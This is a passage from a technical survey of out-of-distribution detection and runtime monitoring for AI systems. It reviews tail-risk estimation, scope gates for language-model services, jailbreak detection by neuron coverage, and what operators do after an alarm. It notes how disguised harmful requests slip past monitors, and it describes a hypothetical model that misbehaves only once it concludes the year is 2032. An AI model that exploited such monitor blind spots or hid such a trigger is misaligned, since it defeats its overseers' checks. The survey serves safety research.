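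Overlap between ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs makes detection harder because the same input can be either. The better classification then depends on how common OOD inputs are, which can't be estimated from ordinary examples alone.

When ordinary and OOD inputs do not overlap, detection is difficult because the gaps between ordinary inputs can be arbitrarily small. Suppose ordinary values fill the range from 0 to 1 except for a tiny gap, and OOD inputs lie inside it. However many examples the detector receives, the gap may be so small that probably none of them would have landed there even if ordinary values filled the whole range. If a share α of live inputs is OOD, every method has an expected error rate of at least α(1 − α) in some situation of this kind. With α = 1%, that is 0.99%, hardly better than the 1% from accepting every input.

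A known minimum distance τ removes this problem. The detector can accept every input within τ of an example and flag the rest, like a record of exemplars with a fixed radius. It then never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms decrease as it receives more examples. But the number of examples in the proof again depends on counting cells. If ordinary inputs in n dimensions are all within a distance R of each other, the proof divides the space into fewer than

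M = (2√n × R/τ)ⁿ

small cubes. About (M/ε) × ln(M/ε) examples are enough for an error rate of ε. If R is ten times τ, M is 800 in two dimensions and about 10³⁹ in twenty. The proof shows that this many examples are enough, not that a detector needs so many.

These theorems are about worst cases. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data have favourable properties, such as a clear distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The network that confused dogs with cats shows that a learned representation can lack this property. A finite input space also gives limited reassurance, because there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of just 20 tokens. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

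### Failures too rare to appear in testing

Testing can put an upper bound on the overall failure rate without covering every cell. If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Developers who see no failure in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, regardless of how many dimensions the input space has.

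The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as tests are added. Ten thousand tests without a failure give a bound of 0.03%, so a service that handles ten million inputs a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. If developers reword 100 prompts 100 times each, the resulting 10,000 tests may provide little more evidence than the original 100, which give a limit of 3%.

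Most importantly, the bound applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. Suppose 1% of live inputs are of a kind that the tests left out, and the system fails on 10% of those inputs. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.1%, more than three times the limit from 10,000 successful tests. A coverage monitor that caught these inputs would help, but it wouldn't fully restore the bound, because the tested kinds of input may occur in different proportions in use than in the tests.

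### Estimating risk without finding a failing input

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate failure rates that are too low for testing to reveal. Let M be an AI system, D a distribution of inputs, and C a program that returns 1 if an action would be catastrophic. The goal is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D,

without having to find an x that causes a catastrophe.

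Suppose a detector C reports a catastrophe only when a representation of the action is too large in 20 particular directions at once. Researchers identify the features inside the model M that cause these large values, and find that each feature is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, and no realistic number of tests would reveal one. But if a single cause activated all 20 features, the probability would be 1 in 100.

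One version of the method works as follows:

1. Describe the inputs with a bell curve in many dimensions, using their averages and how they vary together.
2. Calculate the bell curve that best fits the activations these inputs would produce in the next layer.
3. Repeat this for every layer of M, and then for C, which is also a neural network.
4. Read off the probability that the final output is 1.

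The bell curves give some probability to activations that no test produced, so the estimate can be above zero even if nobody has seen a failure. A second version replaces the curves with independent features, similar to those of an SAE. It calculates these features from the previous layer instead of learning them from data, because data without catastrophes may not contain the features that would cause a catastrophe.

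The Alignment Research Center considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers match. The answers always match, but the method treats them as two separate coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. The curves can also include combinations of activations that no input could produce, which can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. If all such combinations are excluded, the estimate is often zero when a small risk would be more reasonable.

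*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests of several methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs, using small language models with one to four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, the tests used cases where the model's most likely next token was a particular word, such as "tree". For the chosen words, this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method was limited to about as much computation as running the model 100,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually find no cases. The researchers checked the estimates against about a billion samples.

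The most successful method that used the model's internals splits each final activation vector into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 100,000 real samples into ten billion artificial ones, many of them combinations that no input produced. It was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for this by reweighting them. An input made a million times more likely, for example, counts a millionth as much. Hilton and his colleagues have since worked on theory for simpler networks. They conjecture that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling.

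Even an accurate estimate applies only to the distribution D. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may not be able to write news articles from 2032 that convince it. But they could randomise details such as the president's name, so that a few of the possible articles would be convincing, and then estimate the risk over all of them. This works only if D gives the dangerous inputs some probability. If the system misbehaves only on an input that the testers don't know about and can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, the estimate can miss the danger.

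## Whether language model services can reject requests outside their scope

A general chatbot has no obvious boundary between tested and untested requests, because people ask it about almost anything. But many companies use a large language model for a much narrower purpose. For example, an online shop's assistant may only need to answer questions about orders and returns. The reference set is then the service's intended scope, which excludes requests for medical advice. Developers can collect examples of supported requests and use them to build a gate that rejects everything else before the model responds.

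Rejecting out-of-scope requests is easier than recording everything a model might face, but it is a slightly different problem. A gate that rejects such requests accepts those that resemble the in-scope examples, whether or not anyone has checked that the service answers them correctly.

### Two earlier filters

The AI company Anthropic described an early filter for rejecting out-of-scope requests in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The filter measured the Mahalanobis distance between a request's activations and those of ordinary helpful conversations, and rejected strange or harmful requests because they were too far away.

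Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, measured neuron coverage on jailbreak prompts. They first counted the neurons that 1,500 ordinary questions activated in the attention layers, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. Adding 500 paraphrases of those questions raised coverage by 3.2% on average across four models, while adding 500 jailbreak prompts raised it by 15.2%. Coverage also rose in the two models without safety training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates in jailbreak prompts may explain this, in which case coverage partly measured how odd the prompts looked.

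They also built a detector that uses only the number of active neurons in each attention layer, which is 12 numbers for the smallest model. Its average accuracy was 93.61%. However, it learned from 2,500 jailbreak prompts as well as 2,500 ordinary ones, so it recognises a known kind of attack rather than recording what testing covered. On Pythia-12B, the largest model they tried it on, it also wrongly flagged 18% of ordinary questions from a dataset it had not trained on, compared with 5% from the dataset it had. A monitor that looks for unusual inputs will also tend to miss harmful requests written to look ordinary.

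### A linear gate on one layer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, propose a gate for narrow services. (This group is separate from the Li and colleagues who filled gaps in training data and from those who criticised novelty detectors.) Developers build the gate as follows:

1. Collect in-scope requests and some examples of out-of-scope ones. Run them all through the language model and store the last token's activation vector z(x) at every layer. The last token is useful because the model has read the whole request by then.
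2. For each layer, use 70% of the in-scope requests and 70% of the out-of-scope examples to fit a linear score, S(x) = σ(w·z(x) + b). Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. A higher score means that the request looks more out of scope.
3. Use the remaining out-of-scope examples to find the layer whose score has the highest AUROC.
4. Set a threshold τ using another 10% of the in-scope requests.
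5. After deployment, reject a request if its score is above τ.

The language model's weights never change. The gate adds little delay because the model computes these activations anyway. In one measurement, the gate increased processing time from 9.6 to 9.8 milliseconds.

Step 4 uses conformal calibration, a statistical method that limits false alarms without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. Suppose developers set aside 99 in-scope requests for calibration and are willing to reject 5% of valid requests. They sort the 99 scores and set τ at the 95th lowest. If a new request comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. Only the top five places are above τ, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. Li and colleagues state a slightly looser limit for M calibration requests and a target rate ε:

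P(S(x) > τ) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1).

With M = 99 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.06.

The limit on rejecting valid requests would hold for any score, even a useless one. A gate that scored requests at random would reject about 5% of valid requests and about 5% of out-of-scope ones, so calibration doesn't limit how many out-of-scope requests the gate accepts. Calibration also assumes that future valid requests resemble the calibration requests. With a target of 5%, the gate rejected between 1.1% and 8.6% of valid requests on five datasets. The highest figure is consistent with 3 rejections in 35 requests.

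### Adding up evidence over a stream

A single rejection is weak evidence that something has changed, because the gate also rejects some valid requests. SCOPE therefore keeps a running score of the evidence that the gate is rejecting a larger share of requests than expected. The score starts at 1. Each rejection multiplies it by p/b, and each acceptance multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − b), where b is the baseline rejection rate and p is a higher rate chosen in advance.

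With b = 0.06 and p = 0.5, a rejection multiplies the evidence by 8.3 and an acceptance by 0.53. Suppose the alarm threshold is 20.

| Decisions so far | Evidence | Above 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 8.3 | no |
| Reject, reject | 69 | yes |
| Reject, accept, reject | 37 | yes |
| Reject, accept, accept, reject | 19.6 | no |

The total behaves like a bettor's money over a series of fair bets. If the gate rejects 6% of requests, the average multiplier is 0.06 × 8.33 + 0.94 × 0.532 = 1, so the bettor breaks even on average. A bettor who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An operator can therefore check the total after every request, for as long as the service runs, with at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm about the stream.

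Li and colleagues use more cautious default settings, with p = 0.3 and a threshold of 100. At the same baseline, three rejections in a row are enough to reach it, because each multiplies the evidence by 5.

This evidence can reveal a change in the traffic as a whole, but not occasional out-of-scope requests. With p = 0.5, the evidence grows steadily only if the gate rejects more than about 23% of the stream. Suppose 1% of requests are out of scope, and the gate rejects all of these and 5% of the valid ones. It then rejects about 6% of the traffic, which is no more than the baseline. The experiments did not test this kind of mixture, because each stream came from a single source, such as one dataset of out-of-scope requests.

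### Easy and difficult boundaries

The main comparison used the language model Llama 2 7B and tested the linear gate against several standard detectors, including Mahalanobis distance. The datasets were SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), 20 Newsgroups (posts from online discussion groups), CLINC150 (requests to a virtual assistant) and Banking77 (bank customers' requests, sorted into 77 intents such as reporting a lost card).

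| In-scope data | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, linear gate | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, linear gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLINC150, banking | 0.799 | 1.000 | 96% | 0% |
| CLINC150, travel | 0.861 | 1.000 | 75% | 0% |
| Banking77 | 0.671 | 0.958 | 83% | 18% |

Mahalanobis distance and the linear gate both easily separate film reviews from unrelated text. When the out-of-scope requests are also things people ask an assistant or a bank, Mahalanobis distance becomes almost unusable, while the linear gate still does well.

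The linear gate had an advantage in this comparison, though, because it learned from examples of out-of-scope requests and Mahalanobis distance did not. A pure coverage record also lacks such examples. The linear gate's results therefore show that the activations contain the necessary information, but not that it could be extracted using a record of in-scope requests alone.

The advantage may be especially large on Banking77. Li and colleagues treat 38 of its intents as supported and the other 39 as unsupported, which leaves no other intents for training examples. The gate therefore seems to have learned from different requests with the same unsupported intents it later had to reject. Users of a real service will ask for things the developers didn't think of, so the gate won't have learned from examples of those requests.

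A second set of tests puts the gate in several kinds of traffic, with a threshold that allows about 5% false alarms.

| In-scope requests | Stream | AUROC | Requests rejected | Streams that passed the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentences from a translation dataset | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94% | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning task | 0.75 | 40% | 85% |
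| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | 0.45 | 4% | 1% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% | 2% |

For Banking77, the same type of gate with the same division of intents has an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, which contradicts the earlier result of 0.958. The paper does not explain the difference, so the higher figure is weak evidence that a gate can separate similar intents.

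The newsgroup test is probably the closest to real use, because the gate learned from one kind of out-of-scope text (short questions) and was tested on another (sentence pairs). It rejected 40% of the sentence pairs, though this varied widely between runs. Three scores based on in-scope data alone, including Mahalanobis distance, had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 but rejected none of the pairs. The pairs scored as more unusual than most newsgroup posts, but not more unusual than the top 5% of posts, which set the threshold for rejection.

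A gate can provide strong evidence about a stream even if it misses most of the unsupported requests in it. On the banking intents, Mahalanobis distance rejected only 18% of unsupported requests, yet 76% of the streams passed the bar. Evidence still accumulates over a stream because 18% is clearly above the baseline rejection rate.

### The same request in different words

Customers can ask for the same thing in many ways, so Li and colleagues tested the gates on 500 banking requests that a language model had reworded without changing what the customer wanted. A gate that enforces the service's scope should accept the reworded requests.

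| Score | AUROC | Paraphrases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear gate | 0.60 | 13% |
| Distance to the nearest in-scope requests | 0.95 | 73% |
| Distance from the main directions in which in-scope requests vary | 0.98 | 89% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 100% |

Mahalanobis distance rejected every paraphrase, although developers had set its threshold to allow only about 5% false alarms. That guarantee assumes new requests come from the same distribution as the calibration requests, and the paraphrases don't. The assumption can easily fail. If many customers started to write their messages with an AI tool, the gate might reject most of those messages. The test may exaggerate the problem, since all 500 paraphrases came from one model, whose style could be easier to recognise than the varied wording of real customers.

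Both methods rejected a higher share of supported requests phrased in new words than of unsupported requests written in the dataset's usual style. Mahalanobis distance rejected 100% of the reworded supported requests and 18% of the unsupported ones, while the linear gate rejected 13% and 4%. The activations clearly distinguish the paraphrases from the originals, but the difference reflects style more than what the customer wants.

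These alarms are all false if inputs are judged against the service's scope, but the paraphrases are new if they are compared with the wordings that developers tried. Zhou and colleagues take the first view and regard paraphrases as redundant tests that should barely affect a good coverage measure.

### Following features from layer to layer

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use only in-scope text. They record which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features tend to follow each other as a text passes through the layers of a model. Their method works as follows:

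1. Run each in-scope text through the model and use a separate SAE at each layer to find the strength of about 16,000 features.
2. Average each feature over the tokens, and ignore features that are active in too many kinds of text.
3. Keep the ten strongest features at each layer.
4. For every pair of neighbouring layers, count how often feature i in the first occurs with feature j in the second. Call this count C(i, j).
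5. Convert the counts into probabilities, and score a live text by how improbable its pairs of features are on average.

The probability that j follows i is

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD),

where N(i) is the sum of C(i, j) over all j, D is the number of features, and α is a small constant that keeps the probability of an unseen pair above zero. Each pair adds −log p to the score. Suppose feature i is active in 100 in-scope texts and feature j follows it in 50 of them. Each text has ten active features in the next layer, so N(i) is 1,000. With α = 0.01 and D = 16,384, this pair adds 3.1 to the score, and a pair that never occurred adds 11.7.

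Before using probabilities, Shaheen and Mendelson tried a plain list of what appeared in the in-scope texts, which is very close to a strict coverage record. The results are averages over 12 pairings of in-scope and out-of-scope text.

| What the list contains | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.845 | 45% |
| Pairs in neighbouring layers | 0.916 | 39% |
| Triples in three successive layers | 0.913 | 41% |

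Pairs work better than single features, which is expected if some out-of-scope texts combine familiar features in new ways. Triples work no better than pairs. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the high FPR95 to the many accidental pairs in the list, and use probabilities to give those pairs less weight. On news articles, this version had an average AUROC of 0.919 and an FPR95 of 37%, hardly better than the plain list, although the averages for the two versions come from tests that were set up differently.

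The next table compares the transition method with a likelihood ratio, a strong existing detector that also needs no out-of-scope examples. Developers fine-tune a copy of the model on in-scope text, then measure how much higher a probability the copy assigns to a request than the original does. Both methods used Gemma-2-2B.

| In-scope text | Out-of-scope text | AUROC, transitions | AUROC, ratio | FPR95, transitions | FPR95, ratio |
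|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.978 | 0.999 | 11% | 0.3% |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.917 | 0.998 | 62% | 0.7% |
| One category of news | Other categories of news | 0.92 | 0.77 | 36% | 73% |
| Five intents (SNIPS) | Two other intents | 0.970 | 0.975 | 15% | 15% |
| 150 intents (CLINC150) | Requests outside all of them | 0.739 | 0.866 | 83% | 56% |

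The likelihood ratio is almost perfect when the texts are very different in kind, but the transition method is much better at separating categories of news. Neither works well on CLINC150 with its full set of intents. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the SAE features are too coarse to distinguish 150 specific intents, so many intents activate the same features. Using a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, raised the transition method's AUROC on CLINC150 to 0.836 but lowered it on news and SNIPS.

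Some of the misses on news are reasonable. When the in-scope category was business, the gate accepted technology articles about Intel's profits and a quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway. These are also business stories, so the fault lies in how the categories were divided. A real service can have the same problem if its developers' description of the scope overlaps with what they want to exclude.

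The method can also list the pairs of features that contributed most to a score, with a label for each feature. Some of these explanations make sense, such as a link between company takeovers and financial figures, but others don't. For an article about a Microsoft messaging server, one label referred to superconductivity.

### Learning what safe prompts look like

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, T3, that checks whether a prompt resembles safe use in general, not whether it fits one service's scope. T3 learns from about 40,000 harmless prompts and treats anything unlike them as a possible threat. It uses three separate models, each of which converts the prompt into a vector, and doesn't read the monitored model's activations.

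For each of the three models, T3 draws a ball around every stored safe prompt, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours among the other safe prompts. It then records whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many contain it. This resembles a record of exemplars, except that the radius is smaller where the safe prompts are close together.

T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test. It records whether any safe prompts fall inside this ball, and what share of them do. With three models, this gives 12 numbers per prompt. T3 learns how these numbers are distributed for safe prompts, using either a mixture of bell curves or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around a single kind of data.

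The second group of numbers makes a prompt's score depend on the other prompts in the batch. If the batch contains many similar harmful prompts, the ball around each one will be small and probably contain no safe prompts. A single harmful prompt among ordinary traffic would have a larger ball, which might contain several safe prompts. The method may therefore perform better on a large set of harmful prompts than in a live gate that receives them one at a time.

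On six collections of toxic and hateful text, the SVM version had AUROCs of 0.963 to 0.994 and FPR95s of 2% to 19%. Most of the commercial and specialised safety filters compared had far more false alarms. Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, was slightly better on one of the six.

These tests probably make the task look easier than it is. The safe examples are instructions to an assistant, while many of the toxic ones are tweets and website comments. A detector that recognised only this difference in format would also score well, and might flag a harmless tweet. T3's results were much weaker on six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, which look more like the safe instructions. One of its two versions had the highest AUROC on only two of the six sets. On XSTest, the SVM version's AUROC was 0.58, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the best filter reached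 0.84.

Ganguly and colleagues also report that T3 works in more than 14 languages, although it learned only from English prompts. On one multilingual benchmark, the SVM version's AUROC was about 0.98 in every language. But the safe prompts in each test came from the same collection as T3's training prompts. The result shows that T3 flags toxic text in Japanese, for example, but not that it accepts harmless Japanese requests, which are also unlike the English prompts in its record.

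The evaluation of T3 did include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from a benchmark called OR-Bench. The two versions of T3 had an FPR95 of 22% and 25%. Llama Guard 3, a filter that its developers trained on examples of harmful content, did better on this measure, at 15%, but T3's SVM version had the highest AUROC, at 0.934.

### When averaging hides the difference

Shaheen and Mendelson average features over all the tokens of a text, which can hide a difference that individual tokens would show. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every familiar text consists of two tokens with the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text consists of two tokens with (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no method that uses only the average can distinguish them.

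AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction w, the weight of token s is

a_s = e^(β w·z_s) / (the sum of e^(β w·z) over all tokens),

where z_s is the token's activation and β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along w. The method adds up a_s × (w·z_s) over the text and compares the result with the same quantity for the whole reference collection. It squares the difference and repeats this for many directions. If β is 0, every token has the same weight, and with enough directions the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

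In the example, if w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar tokens have w·z = 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and the weighted sum is 1.93. For the unfamiliar text, w·z is 0 for both tokens, so the sum is 0. The squared difference from 1.93 is therefore 3.7 for unfamiliar texts and 0 for familiar ones. Training searches for directions w in which all the familiar texts give nearly the same value, with a penalty that stops w from shrinking to zero.

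The main test used a model that summarises BBC news articles. Such a model can fail on unfamiliar articles. Earlier researchers found that a common failure on CNN articles was to produce the summary "All images are copyrighted". Hofmann and colleagues appear to report FPR95 as a miss rate, as Liu and colleagues did for neuron activation coverage, so their figures cannot be compared with the false-alarm rates given above.

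| Task and unfamiliar texts | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, AP-OOD | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, articles from CNN and the Daily Mail | 0.690 | 0.975 | 92% | 13% |
| Summaries, average of four sources | 0.884 | 0.989 | 40% | 5% |
| English–French translation, average of eight sources | 0.710 | 0.748 | 80% | 75% |

These results use the activations for the input text. A better way of combining the tokens removed most of the misses on news without any examples of unfamiliar text, but it helped only slightly on translation. Using the activations for the translated output raised AP-OOD's average AUROC to 0.774, but AP-OOD still missed 70% of the unfamiliar texts.

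The models in these tests are small and specialised, and AP-OOD learned from 100,000 familiar texts, far more than most services could collect before launch. Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on one small model of the same type as today's chatbots, but left its use on large language models to future work. They note that companies keep their training data secret, that the data are so broad that text outside them is hard to find, and that training in several stages makes it unclear which data count as familiar. A service with a written scope avoids part of this problem because its developers can choose the reference set.

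## What happens after an alarm in a deployed system

An alarm is useful only if a person or another system can act on it. Untested inputs are usually rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### How many alarms are genuine

Suppose a system receives a million requests, and 100 of them fall outside its test coverage. The monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, the review takes about 336 hours, or about three and a half hours for every genuine case.

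A false-alarm rate of 1% is already optimistic, since the graded boxes flagged 18% of ordinary images at the same detection rate in their best benchmark result. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be genuine, and conformal calibration would need about 10,000 in-scope requests to set a threshold that strict.

These alarms are also weak evidence of an error. Suppose, as in the earlier cost example, that the system gets 10% of untested inputs wrong and 1% of the others. The error rate among flagged requests is then (95 × 10% + 9,999 × 1%) / 10,094, or 1.08%, barely above the 1% for requests in general. Stopping was worthwhile in that example when the chance of an error was above 2%, which was true of alarms from a flawless monitor but isn't true of these.

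False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. If a monitor checks each of 100 steps with a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, it interrupts 63% of ordinary tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At a rate of 0.1% per step, it interrupts about 10%. In practice, false alarms may cluster within tasks, because one oddly formatted file can trigger an alarm every time the agent reads it. The same number of alarms then interrupts fewer tasks.

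Plaut concedes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that asking people for help may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents, but he argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision. Hodge and colleagues, in a University of York review, warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%.

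Developers of safety-critical systems write a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its intended domain. When an alarm flags an input as outside that domain, the input may be harmless, but the safety case no longer supports the claim that the system will handle it safely.

### Choosing a response

Hodge and colleagues describe responding to an alarm by asking a human operator to intervene or by switching to a safe fallback that performs less well. A system can also refuse the input, or continue and record the alarm.

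| Response | What it needs | Cost of a false alarm | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or stop | A safe state in which the system can remain | A valid request or task goes unfinished | Doing nothing causes harm |
| Hand over to a person | Someone available who understands the situation | Delay and the person's time | Events move too fast, or alarms are too frequent |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A tested fallback that works from the current state | Worse performance for a while | The fallback has the same fault |
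| Continue and log | Storage, and someone to read the log | Very little | The first error is irreparable |

A factory robot can usually stop and stay where it is, though some production is lost. An aircraft in flight has to stay in the air until it can land, so its fallback must be another way of flying. A drone that can hover can wait for a few seconds or minutes, but only while its battery lasts.

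Stopping can also cause harm when the system is software. A chatbot can refuse a question without leaving anything half done, but an agent that cancels a customer's old booking and stops before making the new one leaves the customer with no booking.

Handing control over to a person takes time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres if its driver takes five seconds to respond. Plaut therefore wants an agent to act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing or following a fallback policy.

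*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the aviation standard ASTM F3269-21 arranges a fallback. A safety monitor watches the outputs of a complex function that developers can't prove safe in advance. If the outputs cross a preset limit, a switch gives control to a recovery function. Torens and colleagues extend this to inputs, so the monitor can react before the network produces a dangerous output.

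The fallback should not be vulnerable to whatever caused the alarm. Torens and colleagues cite a system for taxiing aircraft that switches to a different neural network or a conventional controller when its performance drops. If dirt on the camera caused the drop, a second network that uses the same camera may fail too. Hodge and colleagues mention FORTRESS, which uses large pre-trained models to generate fallbacks in real time and accepts one if it isn't close to a known failure. But nobody has tested the new fallback either, and its distance from known failures is only weak evidence that it will avoid unknown ones.

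Logging an alarm without intervening is adequate only when people can repair the first mistake. It is also a sensible way to introduce a monitor, because developers can measure its false-alarm rate before they let it interrupt the system.

### Agents that ask for help or quit

Plaut and his collaborators tested whether an agent can recognise when to hand over control. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over gaps and avoids enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand wall, because it had learned the wrong goal.

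At each step, the agent could continue or ask for help, and once it asked, a mentor played the rest of the level. The researchers varied how readily the agent asked and compared its average score with that of an agent that chose at random, at the start of a level, whether to ask.

Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was on the screen. If that probability is 1%, the agent asks for help in 39% of levels that last 50 steps and 95% of those that last 300, so it asks mostly when it has been playing for a long time without finding the coin.

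More sophisticated OOD detectors did not beat the random baseline. One of them, support vector data description, draws a boundary around the training data and is the closest of these methods to a coverage record. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than OOD researchers usually study. A list of tested conditions would have caught this change only if it included the coin's position.

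Plaut reports that even the best methods had only moderate success. Deciding at random at each step whether to ask for help works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous, help would often come too late.

In another experiment, Plaut and his collaborators gave language-model agents the option to quit. They ran 12 models on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark in which agents use software tools over several turns. Each model attempted every task with three prompts:

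- the standard prompt;
- the standard prompt with a note that the agent may quit at any time;
- the standard prompt with instructions to quit if, for example, the agent can't rule out negative consequences or needs more information to act safely.

Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The short note raised average safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Safety improved most in commercial models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families, by an average of 0.64, though some of them also lost more helpfulness.

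The instructions may have improved safety just by making the agents think about harm. Plaut acknowledges this and plans to add a safety prompt that doesn't mention quitting. The experiment used only one benchmark, and the agents judged the risk themselves without any record of past tests. It therefore suggests that agents can be given an option to stop with little loss of helpfulness, but it doesn't show that coverage alarms would help them decide when to stop.

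Plaut and his collaborators proved that an agent can ask its mentor for help less and less often and still perform nearly as well as the mentor, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The agent asks when its situation is too unlike any it has met before. Over T steps, both the number of requests and the total shortfall in reward grow more slowly than T. If requests grew as √T, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in the first million.

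The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut calls the second assumption unrealistic, and the detectors' failure in CoinRun shows why.

### Keeping the record up to date

In a deployed system, false alarms and repeated alarms about the same kind of input will continue until someone updates the record. A careful update takes several steps:

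1. A reviewer decides whether a flagged input is really new or only looks unusual to the monitor.
2. If it is new, the reviewer checks whether it belongs to the intended domain. If it doesn't, the alarm should stay in place.
3. Testers collect more inputs of the same kind and check how the system handles them. By the standard used earlier, this takes 59 independent successes.
4. They add the kind to the record if the system passes. If it fails, developers have to fix the system or keep the alarm.

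Skipping the third step turns the record of test coverage into a log of use. Suppose a monitor accepts every input within a distance of 1 from a stored exemplar, and software automatically adds each flagged input as a new exemplar. An input at distance 1.1 from the nearest test raises an alarm and is added to the record, and so is the next one, at 2.2. If this pattern continues, the record extends to a distance of 11 after ten alarms, although nobody has tested anything beyond the original inputs. The monitor then accepts inputs because similar ones have arrived before, whether or not the system answered those correctly.

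A gate makes it harder to learn from alarms, because nobody sees what the system would have done with a blocked input. Plaut and a collaborator studied this problem in theory, using an agent that either acts or falls back on a safe policy, and learns nothing about acting when it falls back. Their algorithm acts near familiar situations and gradually works out how far its skills extend. Over time it comes close to the best possible policy, if rewards change gradually with distance and each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution. For developers of a real service, it is safer to replay blocked inputs in a test environment, if they can, because mistakes there do no harm.

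Updating the model invalidates any record of its activations. A list of tested conditions, such as fog and night, remains readable, but the test results behind it came from the old model. Developers therefore need to keep the original test inputs as well as the compact record, so that they can run every input through the new model, check the answers and rebuild the record.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the monitored model from separate ones wrapped around it. Built-in detectors use fewer resources, but their performance depends on the model's. Separate detectors produce independent results, though they are often specific to one model too. If the environment changes, developers may therefore have to retrain both the model and the detector, and revise the safety case and the description of the operating domain.

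A system's inputs can also drift without any single input looking strange. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which changes a robot's images at once, with plant growth, which changes an agricultural robot's images slowly. They recommend monitoring over several time scales.

One way to measure drift is to compare how often conditions occur in tests and in use. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare test data with the distribution expected in operation:

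D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)),

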